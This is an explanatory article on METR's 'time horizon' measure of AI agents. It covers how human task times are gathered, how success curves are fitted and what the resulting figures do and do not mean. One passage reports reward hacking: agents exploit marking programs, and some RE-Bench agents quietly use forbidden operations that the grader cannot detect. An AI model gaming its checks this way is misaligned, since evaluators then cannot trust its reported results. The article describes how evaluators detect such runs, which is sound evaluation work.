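# Expressing AI evaluation results in human working time

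## From a benchmark score to a length of human work

AI developers, researchers and governments find out what an AI system can do largely by giving it tasks and counting the ones it gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for marking them, and its result is usually a percentage. Since 2025 some evaluators have also reported results in human working time, such as "this model can do tasks that take a skilled person five hours". The best-known such figures come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which calls its measure the time horizon.

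METR tests agents. An agent is an AI model together with the tools and control loop that let it act over many steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and they call the software around the model a scaffold. It runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for its next step.

A task suite is the fixed set of tasks on which evaluators run their agents. METR has built three to measure time horizons. The first, TH1, had 170 tasks when it came out in March 2025, and METR (2026) expanded it to 228 in TH1.1 in January 2026. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), TH1.1 was already close to saturation, meaning it had too few tasks left that the best agents failed. TH2 followed in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant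 model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why a percentage is hard to use

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent solves a problem if its repair passes the project's tests. An agent that scores 72% has fixed 360 of them, but a policymaker can't tell from the score which 360. Annotators estimated that the repairs would take a person anywhere from under 15 minutes to more than four hours. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRIDGE* that a higher score may come entirely from short, routine problems, with no improvement on the long ones.

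Suppose a benchmark has 60 short tasks and 40 long ones. One agent passes all the short tasks and 12 of the long ones, while another passes 40 short tasks and 32 long ones. Both score 72%, but anyone deciding what work to delegate or what risks to prepare for would want to treat the two agents very differently.

The percentage also depends on how the benchmark's makers chose their tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that some well-known benchmarks kept only the questions that the best models of the day got wrong, which guaranteed low scores at first. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, and no single one covers both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do almost nothing useful, and the agents of 2025. Scores from different benchmarks have no common unit.

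### The conversion

Human time is how long a suitably skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete a task. METR first pays people, whom it calls baseliners, to do the tasks and times them. It then runs agents on the same tasks and looks at how their success changes as human time increases. The shortest task in TH1 was picking out which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). Longer ones included finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes), and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (eight hours).

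Agents succeed less often as human time rises, but there is no length at which they abruptly stop succeeding. Evaluators therefore draw a success curve, a fitted line showing how an agent's chance of success falls, and read off the human time at which it crosses a chosen level. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put this formally. Let p(t) be the agent's average probability of success on tasks from a given population whose human time is t. If p(t) always falls as t grows, then for any success rate q there is exactly one human time at which the agent succeeds at that rate, and this is the q-time horizon:

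th_q = p⁻¹(q)

Setting q to one half gives the 50% horizon, and setting it to four fifths gives the 80% horizon. In METR's example, GPT-4 has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, meaning that it completes roughly half of its attempts at software tasks that would take a person 4 minutes. The other figure METR's readers usually quote is the doubling time, which is the calendar time in which the longest measured time horizon doubles.

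Other evaluators use the same kind of curve to report the success rate at a fixed human time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October 2026, up from 23% in March, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

### Five slots

A time horizon has a definite meaning only as a sentence with five slots, all of them filled:

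> [Agent] succeeds in [success rate] of its attempts at [tasks] that take [people] [number of minutes or hours], where success means [rule].

In August 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. This means METR expects GPT-5, in a scaffold METR chose, to succeed in about half of its attempts at self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take skilled professionals new to the project that long. An attempt succeeds if it reaches a set score on an automatic marker.

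Without the success rate, the sentence becomes "GPT-5 can do tasks that take a skilled professional 2 hours 17 minutes". Most people would take that to mean it can do them reliably. The forum user tdo (2025) noted at the time, in *tdko's Shortform*, that METR's 80% horizon for the same agent was 25 minutes. A manager who can accept one failure in five should plan around the 25 minutes. The gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

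Even careful organisations sometimes leave out the success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces the figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", and only then sets out the method correctly, including the success rate. In METR's first measurements, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes but completed several tasks of more than four hours, so its longest completed task was at least twice its horizon.

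A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives it the same sort of job every week may therefore see only successes or only failures.

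The choice of whose time to measure matters about as much. METR's baseliners are professionals with around five years' experience on average, but they have little context for each task, much like a freelancer or a new hire. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If METR had timed maintainers throughout, every task time and every horizon would be shorter, with no change in the agents' abilities. Differences among similar baseliners matter too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

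METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a figure for software cannot be applied to law or nursing. METR also restricts what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is hard to divide this way. An example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

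The same work can produce different results depending on how success is defined. For each competition in MLE-bench, a data-science benchmark, Liu and colleagues recorded whether the agent submitted a valid entry, whether it beat the median competitor, and whether it won a medal. They had to treat these as three separate tasks, since an agent can easily submit a valid entry and still fail to win a medal. METR usually sets its threshold at a human standard, such as the target score the baseliners were trying to reach, and its staff check suspicious runs for cheating. But it has found that agents' performance drops substantially when the marking covers the whole work instead of only what an automatic test can check.

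People often identify the agent by its model alone, but the agent also includes the scaffold around the model and the limits on each run. METR tests scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks, chooses one, fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability, and limits how long each run can last. Someone using the same model in a chat window is therefore using a different agent.

### Other quantities that come in hours

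A two-hour task is one that takes a person two hours, and an agent may finish it much sooner. METR says that its agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer steps, look up less and often write a program in one go. METR does not report how long its agents take, because that varies greatly with the computing provider and the set-up.

OpenAI's November 2026 figures include both human time and agent running time. The 46% success rate concerns human time. The company also counts "agent workdays", each of which is eight hours of continuous running by an agent. The Russian-language news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that these grew from 0.5 to 5.7 per researcher per day. Agent workdays measure use, so 5.7 of them do not equal the output of 5.7 employees, or of any other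 fixed number.

The time an agent can run unattended is different again. METR has stated that "time horizon" does not mean how long an agent can act autonomously. In late 2025 Anthropic said that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours while building a workplace chat application, an example that Rodriguez uses in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* to convey the pace of progress. Nobody can tell from the 30 hours whether a programmer would have needed a week or three months to build the same application. An agent can also run for a long time because it is stuck. Of 31 failed GPT-4 runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating actions that had not worked.

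METR separately studies how much time an agent saves its user. Suppose a user gives an agent a two-hour task that it completes half the time, spends 30 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and does the task personally whenever the agent fails. The user spends an average of 90 minutes (30 minutes plus half of two hours), which saves 30 minutes. But a user who maintains the code can lose time by using the agent. At the ratios METR found on its own software, a task that takes a contractor two hours takes a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes spent on instructions and checking.

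Time savings can also be much larger than a time horizon would suggest when a user runs many agents at once or gets useful help from failed attempts. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes informal polls and interviews that METR conducted with Anthropic staff who had access to the company's best internal model. Staff estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A time horizon can't be derived from this self-reported benefit.

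### Where the idea came from

Kwa and colleagues credit the use of human time to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. In a 2023 post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to an amount of human working time, instead of as a single threshold. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if the majority of experts, each allowed an amount of time t per task, would do worse than the system across most kinds of mental work. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia, a one-hour AGI would sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would write large pieces of software or make scientific discoveries. Ngo explained in the discussion below the post that the time limit applies only to the humans, and the AI can take any amount of time.

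Like Ngo, METR measures only the human's time, but it changed nearly everything else. Ngo's system must beat most experts on "most cognitive tasks", while METR's agent must reach a set score half the time on tasks that are mainly software work. An AI with a two-hour time horizon can therefore be far from a two-hour AGI.

The first commenter on Ngo's post had already raised the problem of expertise, writing that the physicist Edward Witten could use intuitions built up over many years to answer, in one second, many string theory questions that were far beyond any AI. Timing only his answers leaves out those years. Ngo replied that picking questions to suit one expert was not a fair comparison. METR handles the problem differently, by timing low-context workers, who have general skill but no history with the particular project.

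The statistical methods behind the idea are older and come from educational testing. Item response theory is a family of methods that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. These methods rank people and questions on one scale, but the numbers on that scale have no meaning of their own. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the predictions, so adding ten to every value would leave them unchanged. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the key idea of METR's chart is to tie such a scale to something outside it. They name the Lexile Framework for Reading as a precedent.

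Lexile, which American schools use to match pupils with books, measures texts and readers in the same unit. A text's number depends on how rare its words are and how long its sentences are. A reader's number is that of the texts on which they would answer 75% of standard questions correctly. *Does the Reader Comprehend the Text Because the Reader Is Able* (Stenner and Stone, 2004) gives the example of a Harry Potter book that measures 880L. A reader who would answer 750 out of 1,000 questions on it correctly is an 880L reader. Stenner and Stone, one of whom is from the company behind Lexile, call the 75% threshold arbitrary but highly useful, and METR's 50% threshold is the same sort of choice.

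Lexile also has known limits. *Assessing the Lexile Framework* (White and Clement, 2001) reports the findings of a panel that reviewed it for the US National Center for Education Statistics. The panel praised the care behind Lexile but warned that a score could be off by nearly a whole school grade. It also warned that the scale applied to continuous prose and not to the forms, schedules and notices that make up much of adults' reading, so an 880L reader may still struggle with a tax form.

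Lexile scores are easier to produce in one respect, because a computer can calculate them from the text alone. No such formula exists for how long a software task takes a person, so evaluators have to pay people to do the task and time them, or ask an expert to estimate the time.

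## Timing people: where the human hours come from

METR based the human times in TH1 on more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. The attempts provided measured times for 148 tasks, and METR used researchers' estimates for another 21.

The tasks come from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended research problems in machine learning, each with a human time of eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks are software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as guessing which of four files contains a password. METR added them because GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer.

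### How the timing works

HCAST baseliners work on the same computing platform as the agents. METR generally gives baseliners and agents the same instructions and tools, and asks the baseliners to finish as quickly as possible. The human time is how long a baseliner takes to reach the task's target score. METR records the baseliners' screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating, and it discards attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

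In *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin reports that the HCAST baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners had spent on it. Whoever completed it fastest also got their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time and measured the score. It gave baseliners eight hours, told them to do as well as they could, and took the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark. An agent that passes has therefore matched what an average baseliner achieves in a working day. The problems have no natural finishing point (one is to make a model-training script run as fast as possible), so measuring how long a person takes to complete them would make little sense. Baseliners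 could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

The SWAA tasks needed a different method because METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. METR employees therefore did these tasks in a purpose-built web application. Its timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. They did each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in-the-blank task three times. METR wrote 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

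### Combining several attempts

When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. This means multiplying the times together and taking the root that matches the number of attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, the calculation is:

∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2 hours

The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same times is 2 hours 20 minutes. If the slowest person had taken eight hours instead of four, the geometric mean would rise to about 2 hours 31 minutes and the arithmetic mean to 3 hours 40 minutes. One very slow attempt therefore has much less influence on the geometric mean than on the arithmetic mean.

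Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, so people take twice as long as the typical person about as often as they take half as long. They also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the arithmetic mean does. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that using arithmetic means would make the average times about 25% longer. Someone budgeting for contractors would want those longer times, because the wage bill depends on total hours.

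### What happens to failed attempts

Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR calculates HCAST times from only the successful attempts. A "four-hour task" therefore took about four hours for the people who completed it, and other qualified people may have tried it and failed.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the failures out. Working out how people's chance of success rises with time on each task would take far more attempts than METR could collect. Many of the failures also had causes that do not apply to agents, such as boredom, interruptions or a gap in the person's expertise. The pay scheme encouraged some of them, because a struggling baseliner could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, and then moving on to a more promising task.

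But this makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose a fourth person attempts the task in the example above and gives up after five hours. METR would discard the attempt and keep the human time at two hours. With survival analysis, a family of methods from medical statistics for cases where the final outcome is unknown, METR could instead record that this person needed more than five hours, which would raise the estimate. The bias is greatest on long tasks, where baseliners often succeed less than half the time. Kwa and colleagues accept that their times for these tasks may be too short, which would make the agents' horizons too short as well.

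ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 took failed human attempts into account, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would lift GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to between 2 hours 55 minutes and 3 hours 21 minutes. If METR is right that many baseliners gave up for reasons unrelated to the task, the correction should be smaller.

Agents get no comparable allowance, since every failed run counts against them. Kwa and colleagues tried treating people the same way and calculated a time horizon for the baseliners. It came out at about 1.5 hours, even though METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. That is less than the 110 minutes they measured for o3, so, taken literally, o3 had already overtaken the people whose work defines the scale.

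Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low, again because of the pay scheme, and warn against comparing it directly with the agents' horizons. But the exercise also shows that an agent with an eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to a person with eight hours, because METR derives the eight hours only from people who succeeded, and the agent's 50% success rate from all its attempts.

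A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, compares agents with people's actual success rates instead of a fixed 50%. It concludes that METR needs better human baselines because the horizon estimates are quite sensitive to them. The projected date at which agents reach human level is less sensitive. Assuming stronger baseliners moves it from early to late 2026.

### Witkin's objections to the sample and the pay

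Witkin's main complaint is that the baseliners are few and unrepresentative. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mostly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and they made 563 attempts. Witkin says METR's analysis has around three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people, and calls it unscientific to generalise from them to software engineers at large. The average is between three and four if tasks with no successful baseline are excluded.

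METR concedes much of this. Kwa and colleagues say that small samples make their times noisy, that the times may also be skewed, and that their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read "a task that takes a person two hours" as a statement about typical programmers. It is weaker against METR's narrower reading, which concerns skilled workers with little prior context.

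His other complaint is that METR paid people by the hour to do tasks whose duration it wanted to measure, so they earned more by taking longer. But the bonuses for success and speed can make finishing sooner pay more. If a baseliner earns $80 an hour and the task takes four hours on average, finishing first in three hours earns $240 in wages, $160 for success and $320 for being fastest, or $720 in all. Taking five hours and losing the speed bonus earns $560.

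Someone with no hope of being fastest does earn more from this task by slowing down, since finishing in four hours pays $480 and finishing in six pays $640. But the hourly rate falls from $120 to about $107, so a baseliner who can move straight on to another task of the same kind still does better by working quickly. Witkin's objection is strongest for people who expect neither a speed bonus nor more work.

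Kwa and colleagues worry that the same pay scheme could make METR's times too short, because people may abandon tasks that are going slowly, leaving only the quicker successes. Padding would make the times too long. METR could find out which effect is larger by paying a second group a fixed fee for the same tasks and comparing the times.

### Newcomers and maintainers

A person's familiarity with the project matters more than any of these choices. The 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers comes from a test on five real issues in one of METR's code repositories. Kwa and colleagues noted how long the maintainers had taken to resolve each issue, then asked contractors to do the same work. Both maintainer and contractor times are available for four pieces of work. Maintainers scored the contractors' code by the standard they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 1 meant they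 would accept the code as it was, 0.75 that it had small blemishes but was still acceptable, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes before they would accept it.

| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that stopped with a "file not found" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
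| One half of an issue that METR had split in two (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractor who spent 113 minutes on the weighting problem still had not produced acceptable code, so the real gap on that issue is wider than the difference in times.

Kwa and colleagues then ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. The agents failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at the ten-file commenting job, which should have been easy for them judging by maintainers' times. The contractor's 93 minutes is a much better guide, since o1, the strongest of the three, had a horizon of about 39 minutes. Across the issues, the agents did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would.

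This is METR's main experimental reason for saying that its hours are those of a low-context worker. The evidence is thin, with only four pairs of times from a single repository. The contractors also often struggled because they did not know the tools and had to look them up, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. On a project whose tools every contractor knew, the contractors would be faster but the agents might not be, so the two could stop matching.

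Newcomers spend much of their time getting oriented, even on tasks that METR designed to need little context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up a network connection. A ten-minute HCAST task may therefore include only a few minutes of activity that a practised employee would regard as work.

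### Times that nobody measured

METR had at least one person complete each TH1 task to confirm it was possible. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so METR did not count their attempts as baselines. For the 21 tasks with no successful baseline, it estimated the human time from these attempts and from the measured times of similar tasks.

Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best agents. TH1.1 has 31 tasks with a human time of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gave this as one reason not to take the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally, explaining that the suite has few very long tasks and their times are more often guesses. METR now warns on its results page that TH1.1 measurements above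 16 hours are unreliable.

Some of the estimates look wrong. abstractapplic, who wrote one of the HCAST tasks, pointed out in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Alexander Barry, who has built an alternative model of METR's results, describes the estimates as generally quite noisy. Barry notes that METR labels each time in its published data as a baseline or an estimate, so other researchers can at least analyse the two groups separately.

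METR has also checked the annotators' estimates for SWE-bench Verified against measured times. Kwa and colleagues gave six of the problems to baseliners. The four that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours. The annotators had imagined an engineer with a few hours to get to know the code, but the baseliners had no such preparation. This probably explains part of the gap for the three short problems that ran over. Six problems are too few to show how accurate the estimates are in general.

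A common defence of METR's results is that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replied that many of the human times for those benchmarks are annotators' guesses and so cannot provide independent support.

Cost is the main obstacle to measuring more. At $50 to $100 an hour, TH1's 2,529 hours would cost about $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses. In a comment on abstractapplic's post, Thomas Kwa said that METR had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create. Longer tasks are much more expensive to time. If a task takes 100 hours and half of those who attempt it fail, getting the two successful baselines for a single point on the chart takes about 400 hours of work, or $30,000 at $75 an hour.

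Newsroom America describes the human times for TH2's longer tasks as estimates, and Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in an appendix to their TH2 report. A horizon that depends on estimated times is partly a judgement about how long people would take, so anyone quoting one should say how many of the tasks near that length people have completed while being timed.

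### How errors in human time affect the horizon

METR's standard analysis treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final figures, including uncertainty from tasks with only a few attempts or no successful ones. The effect on those figures depends heavily on whether the errors are independent across tasks or all in the same direction.

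Independent errors can be large for a single task. The typical spread between people in the reanalysis is a factor of 2.3. If that is one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, the geometric mean of three attempts will typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. The same assumption implies that the arithmetic mean of three attempts would be about 26% longer than the geometric mean, close to METR's 25%. Over a couple of hundred tasks, much of the error cancels out because some time estimates are too long and others too short. Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

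Random errors do not cancel completely, because they also change the shape of the success curve. Suppose METR lists a task at 16 hours when it really takes six. An agent that completes it appears to have managed a 16-hour task, so the fitted curve falls too gently as tasks get longer. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. It was very unsure of both figures and could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. Counting failed human attempts would instead raise the 50% horizons, so it is unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low overall.

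Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. If every baseliner were twice as fast as the people METR means to describe, every human time would be half what it should be, and so would every horizon. Applying ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for such a shared error to GPT-5's horizon gives a range from about one hour to 5 hours 15 minutes.

The doubling time is much less sensitive, because it depends only on the ratio between horizons:

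doubling time = time between two agents ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

Say one agent has a horizon of 30 minutes and another, released 18 months later, has a horizon of four hours. The ratio is 8, which is three doublings, so the doubling time is six months. Multiplying both horizons by 2.3 changes neither the ratio nor the doubling time. In every version of the analysis that ErnestScribbler ran, the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

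That result does not cover errors that grow or shrink with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but could not test this with the available data. There is reason to suspect it, because METR tries to match people to suitable tasks, and when more than half of those who attempt a long task fail, the ones who finish are likely to be more able. If the people who completed the four-hour tasks in the example above were twice as fast as those who completed the 30-minute ones, METR would have listed the longer tasks at two hours. The ratio would then be 4 instead of 8, and the doubling time would appear to be nine months when it was really six. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

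SWE-bench Verified shows how large such an effect might be. Using the annotators' times, Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of 50 seconds for Claude 3 Opus, compared with more than six minutes on METR's own tasks. The gap was much smaller for the stronger o1, at 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 on METR's tasks. The early models' low horizons made progress on SWE-bench Verified look faster, with a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the annotators' low estimates for easy repairs may have caused this. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the human times may not explain the whole gap.

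## Fitting the curve: from passes and failures to hours

To work out an agent's time horizon, METR needs to know how long each task takes humans and how often the agent completes tasks of each length. METR makes six independent runs of the agent on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task for the original measurements in 2025. METR limits how long each run can last and how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the agent can use. In theory the runs take about a day, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing and staff have to check the results.

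A program marks each run. Many tasks, including all the SWAA ones, can only be right or wrong. Others produce a score on a scale, which METR converts to a pass or a failure using the task's human-based threshold, so an agent that narrowly misses the threshold gets the same mark as one that made no progress.

METR then looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the marking program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the marks. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish.

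In one RE-Bench task, agents must build a text-predicting model without using certain standard operations. They sometimes cheat by using those operations indirectly, in ways the marking program cannot detect. Kwa and colleagues concluded that this did not meaningfully affect their results.

### Weighting related tasks

Many of the tasks belong to families. In one HCAST family, for example, the agent makes crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can make a 3-by-3 crossword is more likely to manage a 5-by-5 one, so ten crossword tasks provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. TH1.1 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, the largest of which has 20.

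METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task that is alone in its family has a weight of 1, while each task in a family of 16 has a weight of ¼, giving the whole family a weight of 4. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would make the family count 16 times as much as the single task, and weighting all families equally, which would make them count the same.

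### The success curve

METR next fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, separately from every other agent's. The curve has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the agent's predicted chance of success. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm on the left is the natural logarithm. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a and b together set where the curve crosses 50%.

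The formula uses the logarithm of human time, so every doubling of the time lowers the log-odds by the same amount, b. Going from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds as going from four hours to eight. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' success rates across tasks.

METR writes the same curve with the 50% horizon, h, as one of its two numbers:

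p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero, so p is one half. The two versions are equivalent, with b = 0.693β and a = b log₂(h).

A computer searches for the values that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. This method, maximum likelihood, heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives the agent a 90% chance of passing a task and the agent fails, that failure multiplies the likelihood by 0.1. At 99.9%, it multiplies the likelihood by 0.001. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore change the whole curve.

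Item response theory also fits logistic curves, but METR sets each task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' results.

### A worked example: GPT-5

METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 were a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Two points are enough to recover the curve. The log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50% and log(4), or 1.386, at 80%. The steepness is the difference in log-odds divided by the number of doublings between the two times:

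b = log(4) / log₂(137 / 25) = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565

a = 0.565 × log₂(137) ≈ 4.01

To predict GPT-5's success on an eight-hour task, put 480 minutes into the formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 4.01 − 0.565 × log₂(480) ≈ −1.02

The odds are e^(−1.02), or about 0.36 to 1, which is a success rate of 26%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
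| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

GPT-5's predicted success declines slowly, with the odds of success falling by about 43% each time the task length in human time doubles. According to the curve, GPT-5 fails one in three one-hour tasks, even though an hour is less than half its 50% horizon, and completes about one in four tasks that take a person a full working day. The 40-hour row is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

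The 50% horizon alone does not determine these other rates. An agent with the same 137-minute horizon but a curve twice as steep would have an 80% horizon of 59 minutes instead of 25, and would complete only about 11% of eight-hour tasks. It would be the better choice for delegating one-hour jobs, but not for someone hoping for an occasional success on a day-long one.

For any success rate q, the horizon is:

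th_q = th₅₀ × 2^(−log(q / (1 − q)) / b)

The ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on the steepness of its curve. For GPT-5 the ratio is 5.5, within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models.

### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish figures like this, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

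Half a minute also falls between the SWAA and HCAST collections, where there are few tasks. Kwa and colleagues say this gap limits their ability to measure horizons there. They also found that agents' success rates jump from one collection to the other instead of following the curve smoothly.

Faulty tasks are another problem. If one in a hundred short tasks has a broken marking program that fails every answer, an agent that never makes a mistake will score 99% on them. The same fault would barely affect a 50% horizon.

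Small changes elsewhere on the curve also have large effects at 99%. If GPT-5's 80% horizon were 20 minutes instead of 25, with the 50% horizon unchanged, its 99% horizon would fall from 29 seconds to 14.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. That is a reason to expect similar growth at 99%, but nobody can work out the length of the 99% horizon from its growth rate alone. Someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 has to test it on the job in question.

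### What "50%" means across tasks

A success rate of 50% could mean that every task is a coin toss, or that the agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half. GPT-5's results near its horizon fall between the two, with about a third of tasks always completed, a third never completed and a third mixed. If it passes half its runs on the mixed third, the overall success rate is:

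⅓ × 100% + ⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 0% = 50%

If every task had been a coin toss, the chance of six identical results would have been 2 in 64, so about 97% of the tasks would have had both passes and failures, but a third did. Whether GPT-5 will complete a two-hour task therefore depends mostly on which task it is.

This limits how much a user gains by trying again. If every attempt were a coin toss, an agent given three attempts would succeed at least once on 87.5% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, the figure is about 63%, assuming that each mixed task is a coin toss. It is lower because retrying doesn't help on tasks that GPT-5 always fails, and even unlimited attempts would raise it only to two thirds. The user must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded.

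Switching to another model may not help much either. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of models' results.

"Always" is a slight exaggeration, since METR runs each task only a handful of times. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task has a 53% chance of passing all six runs. Someone who gives GPT-5 a task it has completed six times should still expect an occasional failure.

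### The confidence interval

A different set of tasks would have produced a different horizon. METR estimates how much the horizon would vary by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results it already has. A computer picks task families at random, so the same family can appear more than once or not at all. It then picks tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task in the same way, recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

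In METR's final TH1 figures, GPT-5 has a horizon of 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281 minutes. The data are compatible with anything from a little over one hour to nearly five, so a figure such as "2 hours 17 minutes" implies more precision than the data support.

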